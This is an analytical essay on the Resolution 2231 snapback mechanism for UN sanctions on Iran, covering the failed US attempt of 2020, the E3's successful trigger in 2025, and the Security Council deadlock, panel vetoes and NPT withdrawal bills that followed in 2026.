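The Council did not add such a sentence. The gap was probably smaller than Berger feared, because paragraph 11 allowed any participant state to notify the Council of non-performance, whoever had complained first, and if Iran abandoned its limits, it would plainly not be performing its commitments. An Iranian notice of withdrawal from the NPT was less clearly covered, because a participant would first have to present it as non-performance of the JCPOA.

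Snapback also restored the same six resolutions whatever the violation. A state could trigger it if Iran held 310 kilograms of enriched uranium instead of 300, or if Iran was found to have a secret enrichment plant. Bringing back only one measure, such as the arms embargo, required a new Council decision. Outside the Council, the complaining state could respond more mildly by restoring some of its national sanctions, since the JCPOA let it stop performing "in part".

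Iran stated in advance that it would treat the return of some or all sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. Both the JCPOA and the resolution record this as Iran's position, and the Council did not say whether it agreed. A state considering a complaint therefore had to expect to lose the limits on enrichment and the additional inspections. The snapback suited a violation so serious that the deal had already lost its value, but it gave the other states much less leverage over a series of small violations, each too minor to justify ending the deal. New Zealand's foreign minister, Murray McCully, who chaired the July meeting, urged the parties not to let "small missteps and misunderstandings" derail it.

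American officials presented the snapback mainly as a deterrent. One of them said on the day of the agreement that it was a way of "maximizing the chances of successful implementation", not a plan for failure. A response that nobody could veto would deter Iran the most, and it would not be needed if Iran complied.

Power told the Council that any participant that believed Iran was violating the deal could start a process that would reinstate the sanctions. At the same meeting, Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, praised the Joint Commission as a "reliable filter" that would subject all disputes to collective consideration, and said that the Council kept its leading role. Commission review could delay a complaint by 35 days, but it could not stop a permanent member determined to restore the sanctions.

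Critics in Washington doubted that sanctions could snap back. President Obama insisted that they could, even if Russia or China objected, New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reported. He also argued that without a deal the international sanctions would fall apart, with little ability to reimpose them, according to a transcript of his remarks from the Obama administration (2015). Obama was right that the sanctions could legally return over Russian or Chinese objections, but the resolution did not guarantee that governments, including those two, would enforce them.

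### No equivalent for the United States

Iran had no automatic remedy if the United States broke its promises. Berger explained that a complaint about sanctions relief would normally start with consultations and a working group, which had 30 days, before it reached the Joint Commission. If this process failed, Iran could stop performing its commitments. The resolution also counted Iran among the participants, so its wording allowed Iran to notify the Council that the United States was in significant non-performance. But the only consequence the resolution provided for was the return of sanctions on Iran.

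The American commitments were also weaker. Under paragraph 26 of the JCPOA, the United States would "make best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal. The administration promised not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted, but only "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", which left Congress free to act. The lawyer John Bellinger, in CFR's *How Binding Is the Iran Deal* (2015), said that Resolution 2231 did not require the United States to lift its own sanctions, although it let the country bring back all the UN sanctions unilaterally.

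This mattered because the American sanctions did most of the economic damage. They included penalties on foreign companies that bought Iranian oil or dealt with Iran's central bank. One of the Iranian officials in The Nation's account said that the UN sanctions were "not powerful or crippling", and mattered because they created a political atmosphere for other pressure. Davenport likewise expected in 2025 that the return of the UN sanctions would have little economic effect. Iran had accepted an automatic penalty for its own violations, while the most valuable benefit it received, relief from American sanctions, depended on who was president of the United States.

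Iran's practical protection was its ability to rebuild its nuclear programme. Rebuilding would be slower than a snapback, because Iran would have to reinstall centrifuges and enrich new uranium, and it would risk more sanctions or an attack. The negotiators could have written a matching rule that relaxed Iran's limits by fixed amounts if American sanctions returned. But Western governments would probably have refused to promise Iran more enrichment as compensation, and Congress would have had another reason to oppose the deal.

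Lavrov said in September 2025 that Iran had accepted the snapback because it was confident it would never violate the deal, and could not have imagined that the United States would be the one to abandon it (Iran Watch, *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's remarks and answers to media questions*, 2025). The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions while Iran was still complying. Resolution 2231 attached no consequence to that exit. Paragraph 10 still listed the United States by name as a JCPOA participant, and the resolution did not specify whether a state that had left the deal could still invoke the snapback.

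## Two attempts to use the snapback, 2020 and 2025

The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the JCPOA, and almost no other government accepted that it could. The E3 (France, Germany and the United Kingdom) tried in August 2025. The sanctions returned after thirty days, although Iran, Russia and China still deny that they did.

### The American exit

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump ordered his officials to "cease the participation of the United States in the JCPOA", in a memorandum quoted in *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2021). Iran complained to the Joint Commission two days later, waited a year for the Europeans to make up for the lost trade, and from May 2019 stopped observing its nuclear limits step by step.

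At first, American officials seemed to accept that they had given up the snapback as well. Trump said the United States was no longer a participant, and the national security adviser, John Bolton, for that reason dismissed the idea of using the mechanism, according to the Arms Control Association.

The administration changed its position in 2020, when a UN arms embargo on Iran was about to expire. On 14 August it asked the Security Council to extend the embargo indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, China and Russia voted against, and the other eleven members abstained (Security Council Report, *Status Update since our August Forecast*, 2020). Six days later the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, hand-delivered a notification of Iran's significant non-performance. The text, which the American ambassador circulated to the Council (Craft, *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the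 Permanent Representative*, 2020), listed violations the IAEA had already reported, including enrichment above 3.67 percent and a stockpile above 300 kilograms. Pompeo also cited the E3's efforts to resolve the matter through the dispute procedure, because the United States had made none of its own.

### Who counted as a participant

Under paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, only a "JCPOA participant State" could notify the Council. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, Craft (2020) argued that the United States was still one. Paragraph 10 lists the United States among eight "JCPOA participants", which in her view fixed the meaning of the term permanently. The Council had clearly considered limits, she argued, because it excluded the European Union by adding the word "State" in paragraph 11, yet it did not limit the right to states "currently" participating. She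 added that only a new resolution could remove a name from the list. She compared paragraph 10 to a resolution on Mali that defined "the Malian parties" by name, and said no government could announce that one of them had ceased to be a party.

She also had to answer the objection that a state cannot enforce a deal it has abandoned. She replied that the JCPOA consisted of political commitments, which the Council had endorsed without making them binding. The United States had therefore broken no legal obligation by leaving, she argued, and it kept its rights under the resolution.

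In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representatives* (2020), four elected members of the Council, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa and Tunisia, argued that the resolution and the JCPOA were "inextricably linked", so a state that chose to leave the deal could no longer invoke the resolution as a participant. They added that the United States had stayed away from all the JCPOA's bodies since 2018. Djani (2020) concluded in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* that Pompeo's letter was not a notification. The E3 agreed, and in *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA* (FCDO, 2020) they called the letter, and any decision that might follow from it, "incapable of having legal effect".

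Craft's argument from the wording was reasonable, because a list of names is an odd way to describe a membership that can change. But the list may just have identified the participants in July 2015. Under her reading, a state could also leave the deal, withdraw everything it had promised, and still use the deal's penalty against the country it had made the promises to. The resolution does not settle the point, and no court ruled on it.

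### How the 2020 attempt failed

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members wrote to reject the American notification, according to NIAC's *13 of 15 UNSC Members Reject US Snapback Attempt*. They included China and Russia, as well as the American allies Britain, France, Germany, Belgium and Estonia. Apart from the United States itself, only the Dominican Republic did not join them.

The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and Indonesia's ambassador, Dian Triansyah Djani, held it in August 2020. He had just argued on his own country's behalf that there was no valid notification. On 25 August Russia asked him how he would proceed as president, and he replied that, given the lack of consensus, he could take no further action (Security Council Report's *S/2020/837* (2020)). If the notification had been valid, the resolution would have required him to submit a draft on continuing the sanctions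 relief by 30 August, unless another member had already done so. Neither he nor any other member submitted one.

Because no one submitted a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief, the other Council members avoided an awkward vote. The United States would have vetoed such a draft and could then have cited the completed procedure as grounds for the sanctions' return. Without a draft, it had to argue that the sanctions would return anyway. Craft had already written that it made no difference whether anyone submitted one.

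On 19 September the United States announced the return of "virtually all previously terminated UN sanctions", according to Iran Watch's *The Return of U.N. Sanctions on the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wrote to the Council the same day that it appeared uncertain whether the process had begun, and that it was not for him to proceed as if it were certain. His response mattered because his staff help to set up the committees and expert panels that monitor sanctions, and publish the lists of sanctioned people and companies, as CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington* explains. They would do none of this until the Council clarified whether the process had begun, which it never did.

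The United States imposed further sanctions of its own and threatened to penalise anyone who ignored the UN measures, but other governments continued to treat those measures as lifted. The Biden administration withdrew the notification in February 2021. By leaving the deal, the United States had lost the power to trigger a penalty that it had designed so that it could act alone, although the resolution did not specify this consequence.

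### Why the E3 moved in August 2025

By 2025 Iran had gone much further beyond its limits. The E3's UN representatives submitted the notification of 28 August (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*), which used figures from an IAEA report of 31 May. Iran then had 8,413 kilograms of enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. This included 408.6 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. The E3 saw no credible civilian use for uranium enriched to that level, and no other country without nuclear weapons was producing it.

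The E3 described the 60 percent material as more than nine "significant quantities". The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The 408.6 kilograms of 60 percent material contained about 245 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly ten times that amount.

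In an earlier letter, dated 8 August, the E3 (2025) put the whole stockpile at more than 40 times the JCPOA limit. The limit is 300 kilograms of the gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. The IAEA's figures are for the uranium alone, so 8,413 should be divided by 203, which gives about 41, rather than by 300, which gives 28.

The IAEA had also lost its access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required its Supreme National Security Council to approve every inspection (AL-Monitor 2025). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board that inspections had stopped completely for the first time since Iran's safeguards agreement began (IAEA 2025). Even before the attacks, the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made, and afterwards it could not verify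 the location of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 26 August Iran announced that inspectors had returned, but only to the Bushehr power reactor, which had not been attacked.

The danger was less immediate than the size of Iran's stockpile suggests. Davenport (2025), in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, judged that Iran was probably not enriching uranium because its plants at Natanz and Fordow were damaged. The E3 were more worried about the material Iran already had, and about losing the Council's involvement while nobody could check on that material. They wrote on 8 August that they could not let Resolution 2231 expire on 18 October without a new agreement, and gave Iran until the end of August.

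The E3 could have notified the Council as late as mid-September, but they did so on 28 August, probably in part because Russia would take over the Council's presidency on 1 October. The events of 2020 had shown how much a president could obstruct by declining to act. The earlier date meant that the procedure would end while South Korea held the presidency.

### The offer of an extension

In July the E3 had offered Iran a way to postpone the snapback. They would support a single, limited extension of the resolution if Iran met three conditions, which the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025) set out:

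- Iran would resume direct negotiations with the United States, without preconditions.
- It would comply with its safeguards obligations again.
- It would address its stockpile of highly enriched uranium.

The E3 wanted inspectors back at the nuclear sites and a report to the IAEA accounting for the uranium enriched to 60 percent. They kept the offer open during the thirty days.

The E3's offer would have given Iran only a few more months of the sanctions relief it already had, with the threat of snapback still in place. One of the conditions also depended on the United States, which had bombed Iran a month before the E3 made the offer. The E3 also could not extend the resolution by themselves, because an extension needed a vote of the Security Council.

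Iran did not want to extend the resolution. A meeting in Geneva on 25 August ended without agreement. Two days later, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Resolution 2231 must expire on the agreed date and accused the E3 of using the snapback to extract concessions (Iran's Foreign Ministry, 2025).

### The September votes

South Korea, as president, submitted a draft only because the resolution required one, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief. The nine votes against came from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Denmark, Greece, Slovenia, Panama, Somalia and Sierra Leone, while Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

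The draft received four votes and needed nine, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. The reversed vote still mattered, because Russia and China could have vetoed an ordinary sanctions resolution even if nine members had supported it.

A week later the Council voted on a draft by Russia and China to extend Resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026. It failed, with every member voting as before. Russia argued that Iran had already met the E3's demands by reaching an agreement with the IAEA and declaring itself ready for talks with the United States. France replied that Iran had refused to make specific gestures and would not disclose the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Several smaller members objected that the text asked too little of Iran. Slovenia wanted precisely defined conditions, and Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with deadlines for restoring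 access and lowering enrichment, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

Araghchi told the same meeting that the draft was a genuine attempt to keep diplomacy open, although a month earlier he had insisted that the resolution expire on time. He evidently objected less to an extension than to the conditions the E3 had attached to it.

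The six old resolutions came back into force at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, restoring the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. The E3's notification had left out one of them, Resolution 1835 of 2008, but the omission had no effect because Resolution 2231 itself lists the resolutions that return.

### The dispute over validity

Russia told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia, Iran and China argued that the E3's letter was not a valid notification, much as most of the Council had said of the American letter in 2020. The three countries based their argument on the E3's own conduct and on the dispute procedure.

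Iran held that the E3 had broken the deal first. After the American exit, the remaining participants promised measures to protect Iran's trade, and Iran complained that the Europeans had carried out none of them. The Russian foreign ministry added, in a statement circulated by Russia's UN mission (Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*), that the Europeans had complied with American sanctions and kept some of their own beyond 18 October 2023, when they were due to end under the JCPOA. It argued that the Europeans had so lost the right to use the resolution's penalties. Iran also described its nuclear expansion as a lawful remedy, since the JCPOA records Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds for it to stop meeting its commitments. Araghchi said the E3 were therefore trying to apply a "remedy against remedy".

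The E3 replied that they had consistently kept their commitments, and cited INSTEX, a payment channel they had set up to support trade with Iran. This overstates their compliance, given the sanctions they left in place in 2023. Iran also has good grounds for saying that the deal began to fail with the American exit, as China argued in the Council. But the test under paragraph 11 is only whether a participant believes there is significant non-performance. The paragraph makes no exception for non-performance that another state provoked, and it does not require the complaining state to have kept its own commitments.

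The argument about procedure is harder to judge. The E3 said they had referred Iran to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020, and that the EU official who coordinated the JCPOA had acknowledged this the same day. The participants had then agreed to allow more time, and the commission met on 26 February 2020. Further meetings followed that year, including one of ministers in December. Russia denied that the commission had ever met to consider the January complaint, and said nobody had activated the procedure.

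Iran claimed that it had activated the procedure itself on 10 May 2018 and that the commission had met twice in response. It said that because its complaint was still unresolved, the E3 could not start a second one about the steps Iran had taken as a result. The E3 answered that the other participants had never recognised this use of the procedure. Araghchi argued that if a complaint needs the other participants' recognition, the E3's own complaint also fails, because Russia rejected it.

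The E3 have the better evidence that the procedure started, since the coordinator confirmed it in writing, but it is less clear that they finished it. The stages were supposed to take 35 days, and the E3 notified the Council more than five years later, after long negotiations about restoring the whole deal. However, they did not have to rely on having used the procedure, because the resolution only encourages participants to use it. The British ambassador told the Council that paragraph 11 required only a notification by a participant.

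Craft had made nearly the same argument in 2020, when she wrote that the resolution required only that a state be on the list. Her opponents replied that the resolution and the JCPOA could not be separated. If accepted, that reply would have helped Russia in 2025, because it implies that a state must complete the JCPOA's dispute procedure before it can use the resolution. The E3 avoided contradicting themselves by claiming to have met the requirements of both documents.

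### The same text with opposite results

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaining states | United States | France, Germany, United Kingdom |
| Had they left the JCPOA? | Yes, in 2018 | No |
| Council president | Took no further action | Submitted a draft |
| Vote on continuing relief | None | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| After thirty days | Only a few governments considered the sanctions restored | Iran, Russia and China deny that they returned |

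Iran was in breach of its limits both times, with a uranium stockpile nearly twelve times the permitted amount in November 2020 and 48 times in September 2025. The wording of the resolution was also the same. The difference was that most of the Council accepted the E3's standing to complain in 2025, while almost none of it had accepted the American claim in 2020.

Governments may also have judged standing partly by whether they liked the outcome. In 2020 most Council members still hoped to save the JCPOA, and only one other member had supported the United States even on an arms embargo. By 2025 little of the deal was left. Governments that oppose a penalty have a reason to find fault with the notification, and in 2020 thirteen of them could all cite a simple fault, the American exit. In 2025 Russia and China had to rely on a disputed history of meetings and letters, which persuaded few others.

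The resolution gave nobody the job of deciding whether a notification was valid. In 2020 the Council's president and the secretary-general in effect made that decision by declining to act, and both cited disagreement among the members. The members disagreed in 2025 too, but South Korea went ahead. An automatic response therefore has a hidden first step, in which an official must treat the trigger as genuine. This step, like the appointment of judges at the WTO, lets opponents stop the process before the reversed vote begins.

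### The effect of the expiry date

The E3 tolerated Iran's violations for six years, then used the snapback seven weeks before it was due to expire. In their letters, they cited the coming expiry as a main reason. This is good evidence that a deadline can overcome governments' reluctance to act, although this one did not determine what the E3 did.

The E3 could also have accepted the Russian draft, which Davenport described as a six-month extension of the snapback mechanism itself. This would have let them keep their threat until April 2026. They refused because it required nothing from Iran in return, and they would probably have faced the same choice again in the spring. Because the mechanism was about to expire, they had to choose by mid-September between using it, losing it and extending it on Russia's terms.

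Using the snapback was also easier to reverse than letting it expire. If the E3 restored the sanctions and later reached an agreement with Iran, the Council could lift them again, and Russia and China would hardly object. The American ambassador said on 19 September that the return of sanctions did not prevent their later removal through diplomacy. But the E3 would need Russian and Chinese consent to get sanctions back if they let the snapback expire and later regretted it.

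Without an expiry date, the E3 would probably have waited longer. Inspectors had just returned to one site, talks between Iran and the United States were still possible, and Iranian politicians were threatening to leave the NPT if the sanctions came back.

### What the threat won from Iran

The threat seemed to produce results during the thirty days. On 9 September, twelve days after the notification, Araghchi and Grossi signed an understanding in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but they did not publish it. Grossi told the IAEA's board the next day that it set out procedures for inspections and notifications at all of Iran's facilities. It also provided for reports on the sites that Israel and the United States had attacked and on the nuclear material there.

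Araghchi described it differently, telling Iranian television that "currently no access is given to the IAEA inspectors", as China Daily's *Iran, IAEA agree to resume nuke inspections* (2025) reported. The two sides would discuss access later, based on reports that Iran had yet to write. The Europeans considered the understanding insufficient because it had no timetable for visits to the attacked sites, according to Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025).

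At the signing of the understanding, Araghchi warned that Iran would no longer honour it after any hostile action, including the return of the old UN resolutions, Iran International reported. If the E3 triggered the snapback, they would therefore lose what they had won by threatening it.

Once the sanctions were back, Iran abandoned the understanding in stages. Araghchi said in early October that it could no longer be the basis for cooperation, according to China Daily (2025). On 20 October the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council announced that Iran had scrapped it (AL-Monitor's *Iran says cooperation deal with UN nuclear watchdog is void* (2025)). An IAEA report of 12 November stated that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the understanding, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran did not formally notify the IAEA that the understanding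 was over until 20 November, after the agency's board had passed a resolution against Iran.

The threat therefore produced a signed promise but very little access. Inspectors could visit Bushehr and a research reactor in Tehran, but they had already returned to Bushehr before the notification. Even the promise may have had other causes. Grossi said technical talks had been going on for several weeks, and Iran had reason to fear more air strikes if it shut the agency out altogether.

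More may have been on offer. Araghchi said that Iran and France had made progress on a plan to postpone the snapback, but that France could not get American approval. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, likewise said that the United States had rejected "understandings" that Iran had reached with the Europeans. Both men wanted to blame Washington, and Araghchi gave no details of the plan. If they were right, the E3 could carry out their threat to trigger the snapback by themselves, but they needed the United States to deliver the settlement they were seeking.

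## What happened after the sanctions returned, 2025–2026

European governments applied the restored sanctions within days and went further than the UN required. Russia and China treated the sanctions as void and used their votes to stop the Security Council from monitoring them.

### What Europe restored

The six old resolutions bind every UN member, but banks and companies follow national or European law, so each government had to write the measures into its own rules. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that on 29 September 2025, the day after the sanctions returned, the European Union froze the assets of Iran's central bank, several other large banks, the energy and petroleum ministries and many oil and gas companies. Trade rules followed on 30 September. They restrict European companies from buying or transporting Iranian crude oil and from selling Iran equipment for its oil, gas and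 shipbuilding industries. European banks may not open accounts with Iranian banks, and some transfers of €10,000 or more need notification or authorisation.

The UN resolutions required only some of the sanctions the EU brought back. None of the six resolutions bans purchases of Iranian oil, for example. The rest were the EU's own sanctions from before the 2015 deal, and its member governments had to agree to restore them.

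The United Kingdom put nearly 200 people and organisations back on its sanctions list on 29 September and 2 October. Its new trade rules, in force from 1 October, covered only the nuclear programme, but the government promised further measures on finance, energy, shipping and software. It also licensed companies to wind down some existing business and to keep supporting the Shah Deniz gas project. Switzerland restored the UN measures but not the additional European measures it had once copied.

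Europe had little trade with Iran left to cut. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to less than €5 billion in 2024, mainly because European companies feared American penalties after the United States left the JCPOA.

### Arms transfers

The snapback restored Resolution 1747's ban on Iranian arms exports and Resolution 1929's ban on selling Iran heavy weapons, including attack helicopters. The earlier UN embargo on such sales had expired in October 2020, so they were still lawful under UN rules in August 2025, just before the snapback.

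Russia delivered attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026, according to an editorial expressing the US government's views on VOA, its broadcaster. If this is right, Russia acted as its legal position implied, and the restored embargo did not stop the sale.

The same editorial accuses Russia of repeatedly acquiring short-range missiles from Iran in violation of Resolution 1747, but gives no dates. American officials had reported such deliveries in 2024, but those could not have violated Resolution 1747, which was not in force then. The UN's later limits on Iranian missile exports had also expired in October 2023. The helicopters are therefore better evidence of how Russia treated the snapback.

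### Oil and the Iranian economy

The snapback's economic effect is hard to isolate because American sanctions had been in force since 2018 and Israel and the United States had bombed Iran in June 2025. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the resulting war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most of Iran's oil. That leaves only the five months before the second attack in which to look for an effect of the UN measures.

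Iran's oil sales probably changed little in those months. China was already buying about nine-tenths of the crude oil Iran exported, despite American sanctions, and the UN resolutions gave it no new legal reason to stop. Companies that track tankers saw no clear fall in Iran's shipments that autumn.

The rial fell to a record low of about 1.1 million to the dollar as the sanctions returned, and to about 1.4 million by the end of December, when a strike by Tehran shopkeepers grew into nationwide protests. The snapback gave Iranians a reason to sell rials, but so did inflation of more than 40 percent and the fear of another attack. This evidence is consistent with Davenport's forecast that the UN sanctions would have little direct economic effect, but it is too thin to confirm it.

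The United States also continued to act on its own, without needing a UN vote. On the day of the September 2026 vetoes, it sanctioned two companies that it accused of moving money for Iran through digital currencies, Lederer reported.

### A committee without a chair

The snapback also restored the bodies that were supposed to oversee the sanctions. Resolution 1737 had created a committee of all fifteen Council members to supervise them, and Resolution 1929 had added a panel of experts to assist it. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that Resolution 2231 had made the committee defunct. The E3 said in a June 2026 statement, summarised in Politis' *France, Germany and UK Warn UN Over Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, that the panel would investigate violations, identify new methods of evasion and help governments apply the rules.

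According to the UN's summary of a Council meeting in June 2026, the UN's staff at first treated the sanctions as back in force from the evening of 27 September, New York time, and restored the committee's website and the list of sanctioned people and companies. They had refused to do this in 2020. But the restored list dates from before the 2015 deal, so the Council or its committee would have to make a new decision to add a company that Iran has set up since then.

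The Council chooses committee chairs by consensus, and Russia and China would not agree to a chair for the 1737 Committee, which they said no longer existed. In a joint statement in March 2026, they said the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish the 1737 Committee or its Panel of Experts", according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts for the panel, but their appointment also required consensus, and the Council never approved them. Before the sanctions returned, Security Council Report (2025) noted that China and Russia might contest both bodies, which would make the measures harder to carry out even if they were legally binding.

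The Iran dispute also disrupted the Council's work on other countries. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that in August 2026 the Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees that year.

Western governments could still get the matter discussed. Holding a meeting is a procedural decision, so it needs nine votes and permanent members can't veto it. Russia and China objected to meetings on Iran in March (Reuters, via Dawn), June and July 2026, and lost each time by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions. At the June meeting, the American representative complained that two members were blocking the report that the committee must give the Council every 90 days. Liberia proposed that the secretary-general's staff report on the sanctions in the meantime.

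| Step | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the six resolutions | Reversed vote | They returned in September 2025 |
| Restoring the sanctions list | UN staff act | They restored it |
| Meeting to discuss the committee | Nine votes, no veto | The Council met |
| Choosing the committee's chair | Consensus | No chair |
| Appointing the experts | Consensus | No experts |
| Renewing the panel's mandate | Nine votes, with veto | Russia and China vetoed it |

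Resolution 2231 applied the reversed vote only to the return of the sanctions. The restored resolutions kept their original procedures, which depended on agreement among the permanent members. Those procedures were workable in 2010, when Russia and China voted for Resolution 1929, but were poorly suited to sanctions that had returned over both countries' objections.

### The vetoes of 17 September 2026

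The committee has no fixed term, but the panel's one-year mandate was about to run out. The United States proposed extending it until September 2027. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*), but Russia and China vetoed the draft.

The vetoes changed little in practice because the panel had never had any members, but they ended the possibility of appointing any. If the drafters of Resolution 2231 had also applied a reversed vote to the panel's mandate, the panel would have continued until the Council voted to end it, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed any resolution to do so. The panel would still have needed a way to appoint experts without consensus.

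The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the draft had no legal basis because the snapback was illegal. Russia may have wanted both to prevent such exposure and to uphold its legal position. Its belief that the sanctions were void would explain why it opposed a panel to monitor them, but in 2024 it had also ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea, whose validity it did not dispute in this way.

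### The precedent of North Korea

In March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension for the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed at the end of April. According to the UN, many speakers said the veto fuelled suspicion. The sanctions themselves had no expiry date and remained in force.

That panel had worked since 2009, and its reports embarrassed Russia. The panel's last report recorded several Russian violations, according to Kenyon's *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (2026), a commentary hostile to both governments. The experts had also noted that Russia stopped publishing official trade data in April 2022, which made its trade with North Korea harder to assess.

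In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team can collect intelligence from its members and publish what it finds, and no veto can close it. But it has no UN mandate, so other governments have no duty to cooperate. Its members are the United States and American allies and partners, which makes its findings easier for Russia and China to dismiss.

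The United States began looking for a similar solution for Iran before the vetoes. On 10 September 2026 its envoy said Washington would discuss options with partners (Kossaify 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). After the vote a week later, French ambassador Jérôme Bonnafont said France would study how to ensure enforcement. One possibility was a team with France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

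Such a team would restore some of the reporting, but it could not settle who is bound by the sanctions, add names to the UN list, or stop Chinese and Russian officials from letting goods through.

### The IAEA refers Iran to the Council

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025. It did not refer the matter to the Security Council until 9 September 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). This was the first referral of Iran in twenty years.

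By then the agency knew very little about Iran's programme. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, had told the Council in July that inspectors were doing no verification in the field. Since the attacks that began in February, the agency had lost track of material and equipment at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities, and judged that it could not recover this knowledge (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*). The agency's last figure for uranium enriched up to 60 percent was 440.9 kilograms.

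The February 2006 referral led to the first UN sanctions on Iran that December. By 2026 those sanctions were already back, at least for the governments that recognised them, and any further measure needed Russian and Chinese consent. If Iran leaves the NPT, the other parties will still be able to point to a breach that the IAEA board reported to the Security Council before Iran gave notice.

### The bills to leave the NPT

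Iran had often threatened to leave the treaty. In June 2025, during the first Israeli and American attacks, its foreign ministry said parliament was preparing a withdrawal bill, but parliament did not pass one.

Iranian lawmakers again threatened to leave the NPT after the referral. On 20 September 2026, eleven days after the board's vote and three days after the vetoes, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported a new withdrawal bill in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 29 September, Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported that deputy speaker Ali Nikzad had said parliament would consider withdrawal. In November, another member of parliament called withdrawal "a serious national demand" and questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal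 a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

By 23 November, members of Iran's parliament had registered several bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but parliament had passed none. According to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026), Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would act urgently once the country's leadership agreed. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had said that Iran might leave the treaty if the fighting resumed.

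Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the American midterm election results had made another full-scale attack less likely for the time being.

### If Iran gave notice now

If Iran gave notice of withdrawal in early December 2026, it would take effect in early March 2027 unless Iran revoked it first. Iran could cite two rounds of air strikes on its nuclear sites, which would be a stronger reason than any North Korea gave.

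| Subject | What would follow | New decision needed? |
|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards agreement | It ends with Iran's membership | No |
| UN sanctions | They continue | No |
| UN order to stop enriching uranium | It continues | No |
| American and European sanctions | They continue | No |
| Fuel for the Bushehr reactor | Russia continues or stops deliveries | Yes, by Russia |
| Further UN sanctions or an order to rejoin the NPT | Nothing, unless the Council acts | Yes, open to veto |
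| Authorisation of force | Nothing, unless the Council acts | Yes, open to veto |

Resolution 1737, one of the restored resolutions, orders Iran to give IAEA inspectors the access they request to verify that it has stopped enrichment. This duty comes from the Security Council, so it would survive Iran's exit from the NPT. Other governments had no such resolution to rely on with North Korea in 2003. Iran, Russia and China would deny that the duty exists, and Iran has not let inspectors verify its enrichment sites even while it is a party to the treaty. The duty would still matter in law, because Iran could not present its refusal as an ordinary consequence of leaving.

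Russia's supply contracts would determine whether fallback safeguards applied at Bushehr and whether Russia could demand the return of what it had supplied. The Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, so it would probably meet within days of receiving one.

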